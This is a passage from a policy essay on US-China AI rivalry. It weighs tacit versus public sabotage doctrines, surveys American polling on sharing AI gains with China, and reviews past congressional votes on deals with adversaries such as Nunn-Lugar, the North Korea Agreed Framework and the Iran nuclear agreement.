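Governments can also cooperate in hiding past attacks. *Secret Wars* (Carson, 2018) covers covert involvement in foreign wars from the First World War to the American occupation of Iraq. According to a Lawfare review of the book, rival great powers often knew about each other's covert actions and helped keep them secret. They rarely had to agree on this openly, because both wanted to avoid a bigger war. During the Korean War, for example, Soviet and American pilots fought each other in the air.

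Hawkish voters are a large part of the reason governments keep quiet about a rival's covert actions. In a review of the same book, Shulsky (2019) notes that publicising these actions would stir up hawks in both countries. *Covert Action Reconsidered*, published in the CIA's journal, makes a similar point. Silence relieves the pressure on leaders and leaves them room to bargain. After a Chinese cyberattack on an American lab, a president could therefore call the failure a technical fault, complain to Beijing privately, and perhaps order a similar attack in return.

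Denying sabotage might work even if the truth was fairly obvious. For *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus (2024) ran three survey experiments on denials that contradict the available evidence, such as Russia's denial in 2014 that its military was helping separatists in eastern Ukraine. They argue that such denials can still reduce the pressure to escalate, although an earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon found no significant difference between denying an obvious action and admitting it.

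Secrecy sometimes fails to limit a conflict. The National Interest's *In the Shadow of War* describes how Iran responded with open military force to an unacknowledged Israeli attack. A tacit agreement to keep an attack secret also requires both governments to control the news. Soviet and American commanders could keep their pilots quiet, but an AI company may have to explain to employees, investors and customers why its new model is six months late.

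### What a secret costs when it gets out

A president who makes a private threat can drop it without anyone at home noticing. That flexibility helps the president, but it also means the threat doesn't commit the president to act. Beijing has to judge the threat by what the United States has to lose and how it has acted before.

An operation can also become public without a leak. Joseph and Malis (2026) argue that people who see their government get what it wanted without appearing to act may infer that it acted in secret, and punish it as if they had proof. Governments therefore stage public actions to explain the success. They trace this in the 1954 operation in which the Eisenhower administration helped remove Guatemala's president, Jacobo Arbenz. If a Chinese lab suddenly lost its best model after months of American warnings, few people would believe it was bad luck. A president might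 announce new export controls at about the same time and credit them for the loss.

The risk of exposure grows with each operation. If each had a 15% chance of leaking during a president's term, a president who ordered four would have about a 48% chance of at least one leak. Voters who might have accepted the sabotage could still object to the president hiding it from Congress.

American law makes it hard to hide sabotage from Congress completely. The president must approve a covert action in a written finding and report it to the intelligence committees, or in exceptional cases to only eight senior members of Congress. Since 2018 the law has treated clandestine military cyber operations as ordinary military activity, so the covert-action rules do not apply to them, but the Pentagon must notify the defence committees of sensitive ones within 48 hours. The rules for a cyberattack on a Chinese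 lab could therefore depend on whether the CIA or the military carried it out.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973, which covers open fighting, requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to withdraw them after 60 days (90 in some cases) unless Congress approves. A missile strike on a data centre would clearly raise the question of whether the law applied, but a cyberattack launched from inside the United States might not. A short attack of either kind would be over long before the withdrawal deadline.

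Congress would therefore have most of its influence after the operation, through hearings, budgets and public anger. Members who knew beforehand would have some reason to defend it, while those who did not could attack the president and their own leaders. Voters would know even less. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CNAS's *Will Biden's 'Severe Costs' on Russia Include Cyber Attacks?* (2022) complained that Americans didn't know what their government might do in cyberspace, and argued that they should know something.

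### A declared policy or an understood one

The United States could publish a sabotage doctrine, with red lines and a ladder of responses like the one that "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes for MAIM. Or it could develop the means of sabotage, warn Beijing privately, and let Chinese leaders draw their own conclusions from what they found in their networks.

| | Public doctrine | Tacit doctrine |
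|---|---|---|
| Backing down | Some political damage at home | Almost none, unless the threat leaks |
| China's ability to comply | Low, because it would look like surrender | Higher, because few people would know |
| Role of Congress | Open debate and votes on funding | Briefings for a few members |
| Main political danger | Voters tire of repeated threats against a nuclear power | A scandal over an operation that nobody had debated |

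A tacit doctrine seems better for avoiding a war and would probably be easier to start. It also suits cyber weapons. According to War on the Rocks, demonstrating a cyber capability can weaken the threat, because the rival will fix the weakness that the attack relies on. The United States could publish what it was prepared to do, but it could not prove much of it without revealing the method.

A public doctrine that Congress had debated and funded, with support from both parties, would be harder for the next president to drop and harder for members to disown when something went wrong. But it might never get through Congress. A president could try to combine openness and secrecy by saying publicly that the United States might disrupt a dangerous AI project, briefing the committee leaders of both parties, and keeping specific demands for private meetings. This version probably has the best chance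 of lasting, but it would still leave most Americans unaware of how far the government had gone. They might first find out when China damaged a data centre in their own state and said that it was retaliating.

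## Would voters accept gains going to a rival?

A government can prepare sabotage in secret, but it could hardly hide a programme that sent money, medicines or AI models to China every year. Voters would hear about it early, probably from its opponents. Pollsters do not seem to have published any survey on whether Americans would give China part of the gains from AI in return for restraint, or any that compares sharing with sabotage. They have asked about chips, research, trade deals and the AI race, often within weeks of each other, and some of the answers look contradictory.

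### Chips, research and soybeans

For the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), the polling firm YouGov interviewed 1,000 registered voters from 1 to 5 May. In the chip question, YouGov told them that the United States was far ahead of China in advanced AI chips, then gave one argument for selling (American companies would come to lead the Chinese market) and one for a ban (the United States should keep the biggest possible lead). A follow-up question offered the compromise of selling chips a year or two behind the best. Even then, 58% wanted to ban all sales, 33% would sell only the older chips, and 9% would sell the best ones. American Compass campaigns for a total ban, but its wording presented the case for selling fairly.

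Of the same voters, 66% wanted President Trump's meeting with President Xi the following week to produce a deal to increase economic cooperation, and only 12% wanted him to take a hard line that would separate the two economies further. Since 58% wanted a chip ban and 66% wanted a deal, at least 24% must have wanted both. American Compass counts 39% of voters as strong China hawks, meaning they see China as a rival or adversary and oppose both Chinese investment and chip exports. Even among them, 55% wanted a deal and 24% a hard line.

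China would pay for the chips in that question, so giving them away would presumably be less popular. In its own poll of 1,068 adult citizens from 18 to 22 May, YouGov asked about sharing research. Only 10% thought American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies, and 53% thought they should not. For medical research, 39% were in favour and 31% against. Both questions involve the same countries and the same kind of companies, so the difference must come mostly from what would be shared. This is the best evidence so far that voters might tolerate sending medicines to China, although 30% took neither side on medical research.

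Farm trade is far more popular. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026), 72% of 1,025 adults surveyed in March would lower tariffs on Chinese goods if China bought more American crops. The share was at least 70% among each party's supporters. In the same survey, 69% would ban American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, so at least 41% must have held both views.

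Opposition to giving AI to adversaries in general is just as widespread. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and found that 77% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans wanted to keep AI from America's adversaries. Only 55% supported coordinating AI standards even with allies, and 26% opposed it.

Voters respond more favourably to broad questions about cooperation. *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026) reports a poll of 1,000 registered voters that the centre-left think tank Third Way conducted from 1 to 7 May. In the poll, 69% preferred cooperating with China on shared interests to opposing everything it does. Three years earlier, the share giving a similar answer had been less than half as large. The wording probably raised the figure, because few people would want to oppose China on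 everything.

### Why the answers seem to conflict

Most of these results are consistent when the questions are read closely. When people hear "deal with China", they probably think of tariffs and soybeans, and they can want more of that trade while wanting to keep the best chips at home. Many also doubt that technology sold to a Chinese company would stay civilian. When American Compass asked voters to choose between two views of Chinese firms, 70%, including 64% of Democrats, agreed that the Communist Party controls both private companies and the military, so helping one can help the other. An American official may see an important difference between a monitored medical model and a military one, but most voters start out doubting that anyone can keep the two separate.

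Americans also have two goals for relations with China that could conflict. *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2025) reports a July 2025 survey of 2,148 adults, in which 62% rated avoiding a military conflict as very important and 58% said the same of keeping the American edge in high technology. Advocates of sharing want to give up some of that edge to make a conflict less likely. Voters who have never had to choose can sincerely tell pollsters both that peace matters most and that China must not have the chips.

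Support for cooperating with China can fall sharply when a survey makes people choose between cooperation and an alternative. *Americans favor cooperation with China despite Washington's tougher approach* (Collitt, Jao and Tsai, 2026) reports a June 2025 survey for the Committee of 100, a group of prominent Chinese Americans, in which 63% of Republicans wanted the American government to work more closely with China's on issues that affect both countries. A month later, the Chicago Council made people choose between friendly cooperation and actively limiting China's power, and only 33% of Republicans chose cooperation. The gap came from the questions rather than a change of opinion, since the Committee of 100 did not ask respondents to give anything up.

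Some polls disagree only because researchers group the answers differently. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 adults surveyed in March and April 2025 rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. When 3,488 adults answered a similar question in June 2026 for Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), only 43% called American leadership extremely or very important. But another 34% called it somewhat important, which brings the total to 77%, so opinion may hardly have changed between the two surveys.

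Voters seem more willing to risk losing the AI lead for the sake of safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research surveyed in April preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a less favourable Politico poll from September, in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind.

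These results are only limited evidence that voters would accept sharing. If Congress passes strict rules, American companies may lose ground, but Americans will have chosen those rules and can reverse them. Sharing would give something directly to China. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards even if they slow AI development, but that question did not involve giving anything to anyone.

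Many of these opinions are also loosely held. *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran* (Montanaro, 2026) notes that only 42% of Americans were following news about relations with China even somewhat closely. In the Pew survey, 36% thought China was ahead in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. Washington would be assuming that the United States leads in AI if it offered to share its gains. Americans who believe China is already ahead would see the offer as helping the country that is winning.

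### Does China's gain count against a deal?

A voter might reject a deal that made Americans better off because it also made China better off. Scholars call one side's gains compared with the other's its *relative gains*. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), the political scientists Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim tested how much relative gains matter to Americans. They described trade policies to a national sample and varied whether Americans and people in the trading partner's country gained or lost.

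Respondents cared more about Americans than about foreigners. Those who saw trade as a competition between countries even preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt the other country over one that helped both.

A simple formula shows what this means for sharing. Let *G* be what Americans gain from a deal, *H* what China gains, and *k* how strongly a voter dislikes each unit that goes to China. The voter supports the deal if:

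*G* > *k* × *H*

Suppose a sharing deal is worth 10 to Americans, mostly because it makes war less likely, and 5 to China. A voter who doesn't care what China gets has a *k* of 0 and supports the deal. A voter who counts every Chinese gain as an equal American loss has a *k* of 1 and also supports it, because 10 is more than 5. Only voters with a *k* above 2, who count every Chinese gain as an American loss more than twice as large, oppose it.

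But a prevented war is hard to see. If voters notice only a fifth of the American gain, *G* falls to 2 and anyone with a *k* above 0.4 opposes the deal, so people who mind China's gains only moderately would join hawks in opposing it. A deal that also brought Americans visible benefits, such as cheaper medicines or orders for farm goods, would do better with voters, even if those benefits were worth much less than the peace.

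The dislike of Chinese gains has limits. In the YouGov poll, 55% thought that trade with the United States made China better off, but 48% thought that trade with China made the United States better off, against 14% who said worse off. American Compass, which is itself critical of that trade, found that 59% of voters thought the relationship had been good for the United States overall. People are used to buying Chinese goods and may not feel that each purchase strengthens a rival. Like these polls, Mutz and Kim's research was about trade. AI would probably make people feel more competitive, since politicians constantly describe it as a race.

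Many opponents of chip sales seem to worry more about the Chinese government than about the size of the American lead. American Compass asked voters who opposed at least some exports to pick the most convincing reason. Among those who wanted a total ban, 44% chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian regime, while 17% chose the argument that the countries are in a race and anything sold to China "helps them and hurts us". This is discouraging for plans to share gains while keeping the United States well ahead, because a large lead would not make the Chinese government less authoritarian.

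### Aid to governments that voters dislike

Americans have sometimes paid governments they disliked in order to get something in return. In *How Do People Evaluate Foreign Aid to 'Nasty' Regimes?* (2020), Tobias Heinrich and Yoshiharu Kobayashi ran an experiment in which people judged aid to governments that rigged elections, silenced the press or abused human rights. Respondents strongly disliked this aid but valued the policy benefits it could buy. Their moral objections largely disappeared if their own government engaged more with the country.

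This finding is more encouraging for sharing than most of the polls, because it suggests that voters can accept a deal they dislike if they know what they are getting in return. But unpleasant governments that receive aid are usually too weak to threaten the donor. Voters who would pay a minor dictator for the use of an airbase might still refuse to pay China to stop a training run, particularly if nobody could prove that the run had stopped.

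Voters would probably also overestimate the cost. In polls by KFF, a health policy organisation, Americans have on average put foreign aid at about a quarter of the federal budget, when the true figure has been around 1%. In a KFF poll published in 2015, 56% said that the United States spent too much on aid, but only 28% said so after hearing the real figure. The illustrative payment of $50 billion a year to China would be about 0.7% of a federal budget of $7 trillion. Correcting voters' estimates would help only with those who objected to the cost.

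General goodwill does little to protect foreign aid. In the Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026), which covered 1,254 adults in late May and early June, 33% wanted foreign aid to be a major focus of foreign policy, 44% a minor one, and 21% not a focus at all. So roughly three-quarters accepted at least some aid. Yet in 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the main American aid agency, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that it was cancelling 83% of the agency's programmes. Charities and contractors protested, but the people who lost most lived abroad and could not vote in American elections.

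Some Republicans defended particular aid programmes. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $8 billion in foreign aid that it had already approved, but it spared $400 million for PEPFAR after Republican senators objected. PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV, has saved millions of lives. Politicians from farm states tried to save Food for Peace, which buys American crops for hungry people overseas, by moving it to the Department of Agriculture.

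A sharing programme would start in a weak position because few charities would campaign for payments to Beijing. Its most reliable defenders would be Americans who made money from it, such as drug companies with Chinese customers or farmers whose exports depended on the agreement. Its designers therefore have a reason to include such groups from the start, even if a cash transfer would be cheaper.

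### Gift, purchase, insurance or joint venture

Advocates could describe the same transfer in different ways. It would be hardest to defend as a gift, and YouGov's question about sharing AI research sounds most like that description because China would give nothing in return.

The Reagan Institute asked half its sample about a trade deal in which the United States would ease limits on selling China advanced technology "that could have military uses". In return, China would supply rare earth minerals and buy more American farm products. Support was 48% and opposition 44%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Opposition was about 25 points lower than the 69% who told the Chicago Council that they would prohibit sensitive sales. The surveys used different samples and wording, but specifying what the United States would receive probably explains part of the difference. However, 24% were strongly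 against the deal and 15% strongly in favour. Support for an AI deal could also be lower, because voters can picture soybean shipments more easily than a Chinese lab halting some of its work.

A president could instead describe sharing as insurance against a disaster. The closest evidence comes from a University of Maryland survey about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. After considering arguments on both sides, most respondents found it convincing that American restraint could give enemies the upper hand. They still found the case for the treaty stronger, especially the risk that such weapons might get out of control. So voters can support restraint after hearing the main objection to it. But the treaty would require concessions from both sides, whereas a sharing policy would give benefits to a rival.

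Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory. China Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported high support among Americans for "joining forces to drive technological innovation that benefits both countries and the world", though that wording is hard to object to.

| Framing | Closest survey question | Result | What the question leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | Sharing AI research with Chinese firms (YouGov) | 10% for, 53% against | Anything in return |
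| Purchase | Easing technology limits for minerals and farm orders (Reagan Institute) | 48% for, 44% against | AI, and any promise of restraint |
| Insurance | A treaty against autonomous weapons (University of Maryland) | 74% for | Any payment to a rival |
| Joint venture | "Joining forces" on innovation (China Daily) | 65% for | Cost, security and control |

The table cannot show the effect of framing alone, because the questions differ in what they offer voters as well as in how they are framed. A proper test would describe the same transfer to four randomly chosen groups, using a different framing for each.

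Answers to more specific questions suggest that a joint venture would get less than 65% support. American Compass asked whether the United States should encourage Chinese companies to invest and build factories in America. The question mentioned the jobs and the chance to learn from competitors, but 59% of respondents said the country should prevent it. A laboratory working on the most powerful AI systems would raise more suspicion than a car factory.

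Survey results on who should run advanced AI are more hopeful. The conference paper *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports whom RAND's panel of 2,000 adults would trust most to manage and operate it. The most common single answer was "none of the above," but more than half of those who named an institution chose either a multinational partnership or one between government and business. People who thought it important to monitor AI were especially likely to choose the multinational partnership.

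The question did not specify whether China would be one of the partners, which could matter a great deal. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI, on a scale from 0 to 10, raised the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 14%, which makes the odds almost four times as high across the whole scale. The same concern had no clear effect on support for a multinational partnership, but respondents may well have been imagining partners like Britain and Japan rather than China.

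### Sharing with Americans first

Voters care more about protecting American jobs than about competing with China. In an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect American workers as AI develops, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In Third Way's poll, protecting jobs and supply chains was also among the most important issues in relations with China, and strengthening alliances in Asia was among the least important.

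So a president would be wise to make sure that Americans had received their share before China received anything. No survey has tested this, but the AI Policy Institute asked a similar question about data centres, which many people do not want near their homes. Given a choice between a local ban and a data centre with no AI rules, 57% of respondents chose the ban and 21% the data centre. When the data centre came with safety requirements and job protections, such as retraining for workers, 38% chose the ban and 47% the data centre. These guarantees more than doubled support for the data centre, although it is unclear from the survey how much of the effect came from the job protections.

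The guarantees would have to be easy to see. A yearly payment to every household would probably work better than a promise that AI profits would eventually lower taxes. The household payments would have to start well before the first transfer to China, or opponents would call them a bribe. Voters would also link the two payments, so if the American payment fell in a bad year while China's did not, the agreement might not last until the next election.

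A payment at home would not reassure people who mainly fear what the Chinese government would do with AI. American Compass' figures suggest that they make up roughly a quarter of all voters, since 58% of voters want a total chip ban and 44% of those give the danger of AI in authoritarian hands as their reason. Some of them might still agree to send China medicines or cash.

### Party and generation

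Republicans are more worried than Democrats about losing the AI race, but they disagree among themselves about China. In the Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports a July 2026 Chicago Council survey in which 57% of Americans favoured friendly cooperation with China and 40% favoured limiting its power. About six in ten Republicans support Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement, and 63% of those supporters wanted to limit China's power, while 57% of other Republicans preferred cooperation.

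Trump had been pursuing better relations with China since May, but by July most of his own movement still did not support the effort. That suggests even a popular leader could not get supporters to accept sharing AI profits with a rival just by telling them to. It also casts some doubt on the common assumption that a hawkish president can make peace more easily than a dovish one because nobody suspects a hawk of weakness. But Trump's supporters had had only a few weeks to change their minds, and he had not asked them to accept anything like profit sharing.

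Democrats look more open to sharing, but their views have changed quickly. The percentage who would prohibit sensitive technology sales to China fell from 78% in 2024 to 56% in July 2025, and was 61% in March 2026. The Chicago Council thinks some Democrats may have disliked Trump's version of competition with China more than competition itself. If so, part of their openness could disappear under a Democratic president, who might then have less party support for a sharing deal than the 2026 polls suggest.

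Age makes at least as much difference as party. Jin and Kafura (2026) report in *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China* that about 80% of Baby Boomers and Generation X would prohibit sensitive technology sales to China, compared with 62% of Millennials and 49% of Generation Z. In American Compass' survey, only 39% of Generation Z wanted a total ban on chip sales. That group had just 122 members, giving a margin of error of about 9 points, but both surveys found younger people less supportive of restrictions.

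Support for sharing may grow as younger voters replace older ones, but that would take decades, and an agreement on AI might have to survive the next ten years. Younger people may also change their views. Support for friendly cooperation with China among Generation Z rose from 38% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and support that rose so quickly could fall again after a spying scandal or a cyberattack on an American hospital. Even in Generation Z, only 12% would sell China the most advanced chips, according to American Compass' survey.

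### If voters had to choose

The polls on sharing do not show that voters would prefer sabotage. The surveys about strikes on foreign facilities asked about American military attacks, often in a crisis that had already begun, so their percentages are not comparable with those on chips or research. The Reagan Institute asked more generally whether the United States is better off "acting decisively and with strength before threats grow larger" or showing restraint, and 46% chose acting while 49% chose restraint. That near-even split gives little indication of how voters would divide over sabotaging a Chinese data centre.

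A useful survey would tell respondents the likely cost and risks of each policy. One randomly chosen group might read that sharing would cost $50 billion a year and might help China's army. Another might read that sabotage would cost little but might lead China to attack American power stations. Both groups would see the same estimate of how much their policy would reduce the risk of war. After answering, respondents would read opponents' strongest argument against the policy and answer again, because either policy would have to survive years of such criticism.

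The survey should also let people reject both sharing gains and threatening sabotage. Judging by the polls of 2026, many Americans would like to keep the best chips at home, sell China soybeans, regulate their own AI companies and stay out of a war. Supporters of either policy would answer that this does not address the most dangerous part of the race, since China would still be building its own systems and have reason to fear American ones.

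## How legislatures have treated deals with adversaries

Congress has voted several times on whether to pay, supply or trade with governments that most members distrusted. Those votes are a better guide than polls to how a sharing deal with China would fare, because members knew the terms and had to defend their votes to constituents. But none of the deals involved AI, and most of the governments that benefited were much weaker than China is now.

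### Four ways to make the commitment

A president could commit the United States to sharing AI gains by treaty, ordinary statute, yearly appropriations, or an executive agreement that Congress never votes on.

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. Republicans held the Senate by 53 to 47 before the midterms (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*). From January 2027 the Democratic caucus will have 56 members (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*), leaving 44 Republicans. A treaty supported by the whole Democratic caucus would still need 11 Republican votes, and any 34 senators could defeat it.

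Any treaty that reaches this Senate will almost certainly come from President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029. If 40 of the 44 Republicans supported him, he would need 27 Democrats, just under half their caucus. If only half the Republicans did, he would need 45 Democrats, or 80% of them. Many Democrats might like such a treaty but hesitate to give him a diplomatic victory.

A statute needs a majority in each house and the president's signature, but Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate, so four Republicans would be enough if all the Democrats agreed. In the House, Democrats led by 254 to 168 on 12 November with 13 seats undecided, according to *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi Senate seat* (2026), a news report republished by Ya Libnan. They could lose 36 of their members on a vote and still have the 218 needed for a majority.

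Congress must also appropriate any money promised, normally every year. If it had a 90% chance of approving the money each year, the chance of ten approvals in a row would be about 35%.

An executive agreement avoids these votes. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for Congress, notes that the United States makes most of its international commitments outside the treaty process. Some are legally binding, while others carry only moral and political pressure to comply. Congress could pass a law to stop an agreement, but the president could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses. So 34 senators, the number that can defeat a treaty, would also be enough to protect an executive agreement.

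| Route | Votes needed in the new Senate | Easiest way to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 | A president withdraws |
| Statute | 60 to end debate, then a majority | Congress repeals it |
| Yearly appropriation | The same as a statute, every year | Either house refuses the money |
| Executive agreement | None | The next president cancels it |

A treaty is harder to obtain than the other three but not always harder to leave. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both without a Senate vote. A statute would probably protect a sharing programme better, though Congress could still refuse to fund it.

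### Paying to destroy Soviet weapons

In August 1991, shortly after a failed coup in Moscow, Les Aspin, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, proposed spending $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union. He called this "defense by different means", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Defense Funds Asked for Soviets*. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, objected that the plan would break a budget agreement, and the Senate Republican leader, Bob Dole, called it a "raid" on the defence budget.

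That November, Aspin and his Senate counterpart, Sam Nunn, added the $1 billion to a $291 billion defence bill while House and Senate negotiators were settling the final text. They had to remove it about a week later. The Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill* describes opposition from both parties. The economy was weak, Democrats were accusing President George H. W. Bush of ignoring problems at home, and one of them had just won an upset Senate election with that message. Bush said only that he had "no objection" to the aid. Nunn complained that colleagues privately told him the plan was right but their constituents wanted America to look after its own people.

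Less than a month later, the Senate voted 86–8 to let Bush spend up to $500 million on dismantling Soviet nuclear weapons, and 87–7 for another $200 million to fly food and medicine to Soviet cities. The new plan was only 30% smaller than the old one, so the lower price can't explain most of the change. Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar had narrowed the plan to focus on the danger of losing central control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’*. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* reports that party leaders also agreed to stop using the issue against each other, and that the White House now supported the plan. The final law provided $400 million for the weapons and $100 million for the airlift.

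The Nunn–Lugar programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads in former Soviet states. Much of the money went to American contractors, and supporters could tell voters how many missiles and submarines the programme had destroyed. Broader aid to those states was less secure. The Senate passed a bill for economic and technical aid by 76–20 in July 1992, but some members held it up to win domestic economic legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Former Soviet Union and U.S. Foreign Assistance in 1992*.

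The agreement behind the Nunn-Lugar programme's work in Russia expired in June 2013, and a narrower one replaced it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2013). By then Russia was richer and less willing to give Americans access to its weapons sites. In 2014 the Arms Control Association wrote that Congress had become less inclined to send Russia money. Still, *The Sun Sets on Nunn-Lugar in Russia* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2013) credits the programme with more than twenty years of cooperation, which would be an excellent result for an AI agreement.

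The United States could copy parts of this, for instance by paying American firms to help Chinese labs protect dangerous models from terrorists. Voters might accept that as self-defence. But the Soviet Union asked for help in 1991 because it could not afford to dismantle its weapons. China can afford its own computer security, and it might suspect the American firms of spying.

### Oil and reactors for North Korea

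In October 1994 the Clinton administration signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze its nuclear programme. In return, North Korea would get two nuclear reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, with a combined output of 2,000 megawatts, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the reactors were ready. Clinton did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty. Republicans won both houses of Congress less than three weeks later, and many of them called the deal a reward for blackmail.

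South Korea promised to pay about 70% of the cost of the reactors, and Japan about $1 billion. The American share was mostly oil, and Congress had to approve about $30 million a year for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*. This was a tiny part of the federal budget, but too little to cover the oil. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, put the cost of the first 1.9 million tonnes at about $222 million, or $117 a tonne. At that price, 500,000 tonnes a year would cost about $58 million. Deliveries were irregular for the first three years because the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), the international consortium that bought the oil, often ran short of money.

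The agreement promised a fixed quantity of oil, so its cost rose with the oil price. The annual cost had passed $100 million by the time the Congressional Research Service (2002) reviewed the deal. An AI agreement that promised China a fixed amount of computing power would carry a similar risk, since a chip shortage could double the cost even if China received no more.

The agreement nearly lost its American funding in 1998, after North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan and American intelligence found a suspicious underground site. The House voted to prohibit any money for KEDO. The final law still allowed up to $35 million with conditions, according to the congressional text posted by the Nautilus Institute (2015), a research group. Congress also made Clinton appoint a coordinator for North Korea policy and send it regular reports, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress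 Okays KEDO Funding; Japan Lifts LWR Funding Block*. So a hostile Congress did not end the agreement, but opponents could try again with each budget.

In 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme. Under pressure from George W. Bush's administration, KEDO stopped oil shipments beginning in December. North Korea then announced that it would restart the plants it had frozen for eight years, and it expelled the international inspectors (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Critics saw the secret programme as proof that North Korea had taken the payment and cheated. Defenders replied that without the freeze, the plants could have produced plutonium for many bombs during those years. Both arguments are reasonable, and the same dispute would follow any AI deal that China kept only in part.

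### The Iran deal and a planeload of cash

The 2015 nuclear agreement gave Iran relief from sanctions, including the use of about $50 billion of its own money, in return for limits on its nuclear work and close inspections. President Obama treated the agreement as a political commitment, not a treaty. That March, before the negotiations ended, 47 Republican senators had written to Iran's leaders warning that the next president could cancel such a deal immediately.

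Congress insisted on reviewing the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under a law that the Senate passed by 98–1. The law let Congress pass a resolution disapproving the agreement, but Obama could veto it. In September the House rejected a motion of approval by 269–162. In the Senate, opponents of the agreement needed 60 votes to end debate on a resolution of disapproval and lost 58–42, so Obama didn't have to use his veto. The agreement therefore took effect with only 42 supporters in the Senate, although a treaty would have needed 67.

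Opponents argued that the limits would expire too soon, that Iran would cheat, and that it would spend the money on armed groups in the Middle East. A much smaller payment became notorious. In January 2016 the administration flew $400 million in foreign banknotes to Iran around the time Iran released several American prisoners. The money settled part of Iran's claim over American weapons it had paid for before its 1979 revolution and never received. When newspapers reported the flight that August, Republicans called it a ransom, and the State Department admitted that it had held the money back until the prisoners were free.

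The cash was less than 1% of the $50 billion, and the administration said the United States already owed it to Iran. But voters could picture banknotes on an aircraft far more easily than a change in banking rules, and Trump talked about the cash repeatedly in the last months of his 2016 campaign. In May 2018, less than three years after the agreement was reached, he withdrew from it, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Similarly, a candidate who won an election by promising to end an AI deal with China might end it even if China had fully complied.

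### Conditions on trade with Moscow and Beijing

Trade concessions are easier to defend than payments, but Congress can demand something in return that the president did not negotiate. In 1972 the Nixon administration agreed to give Soviet goods the same low tariffs as goods from most other countries, and the Soviet Union agreed to repay part of its Second World War debts. That summer the Soviet government imposed a heavy tax on educated citizens who wanted to emigrate, many of them Jewish. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik then proposed denying the lower tariffs to any communist country that did not let its people leave.

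The House adopted the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which tied Soviet trade benefits to freedom of emigration, by 319–80 in 1973. The Senate passed a version with a presidential waiver by 88–0 the next year. Congress also tightly limited government loans for Soviet trade. In January 1975 the Soviet Union rejected the whole trade agreement. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, though it later rose again. Jackson's supporters thought the United States should secure some freedom for Soviet citizens in return for a concession as valuable as trade. Nixon's officials thought quiet diplomacy was already achieving this, and the drop in emigration gives their view some support. If Congress similarly made an AI deal conditional on the treatment of Uyghurs or Hong Kong, the condition could appeal to members but might lead Beijing to abandon the deal.

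The same law had a different effect on China. From 1980 American presidents used the waiver, which they had to renew every year, to give Chinese goods low tariffs. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, members of Congress tried repeatedly to end or restrict the arrangement. In March 1992 the Senate voted 60–38 in favor of overriding a presidential veto of new conditions, six votes short of the number needed. The low tariffs survived every yearly review until 2000, when Congress voted to make them permanent, by 237–197 in the House and 83–15 in the Senate.

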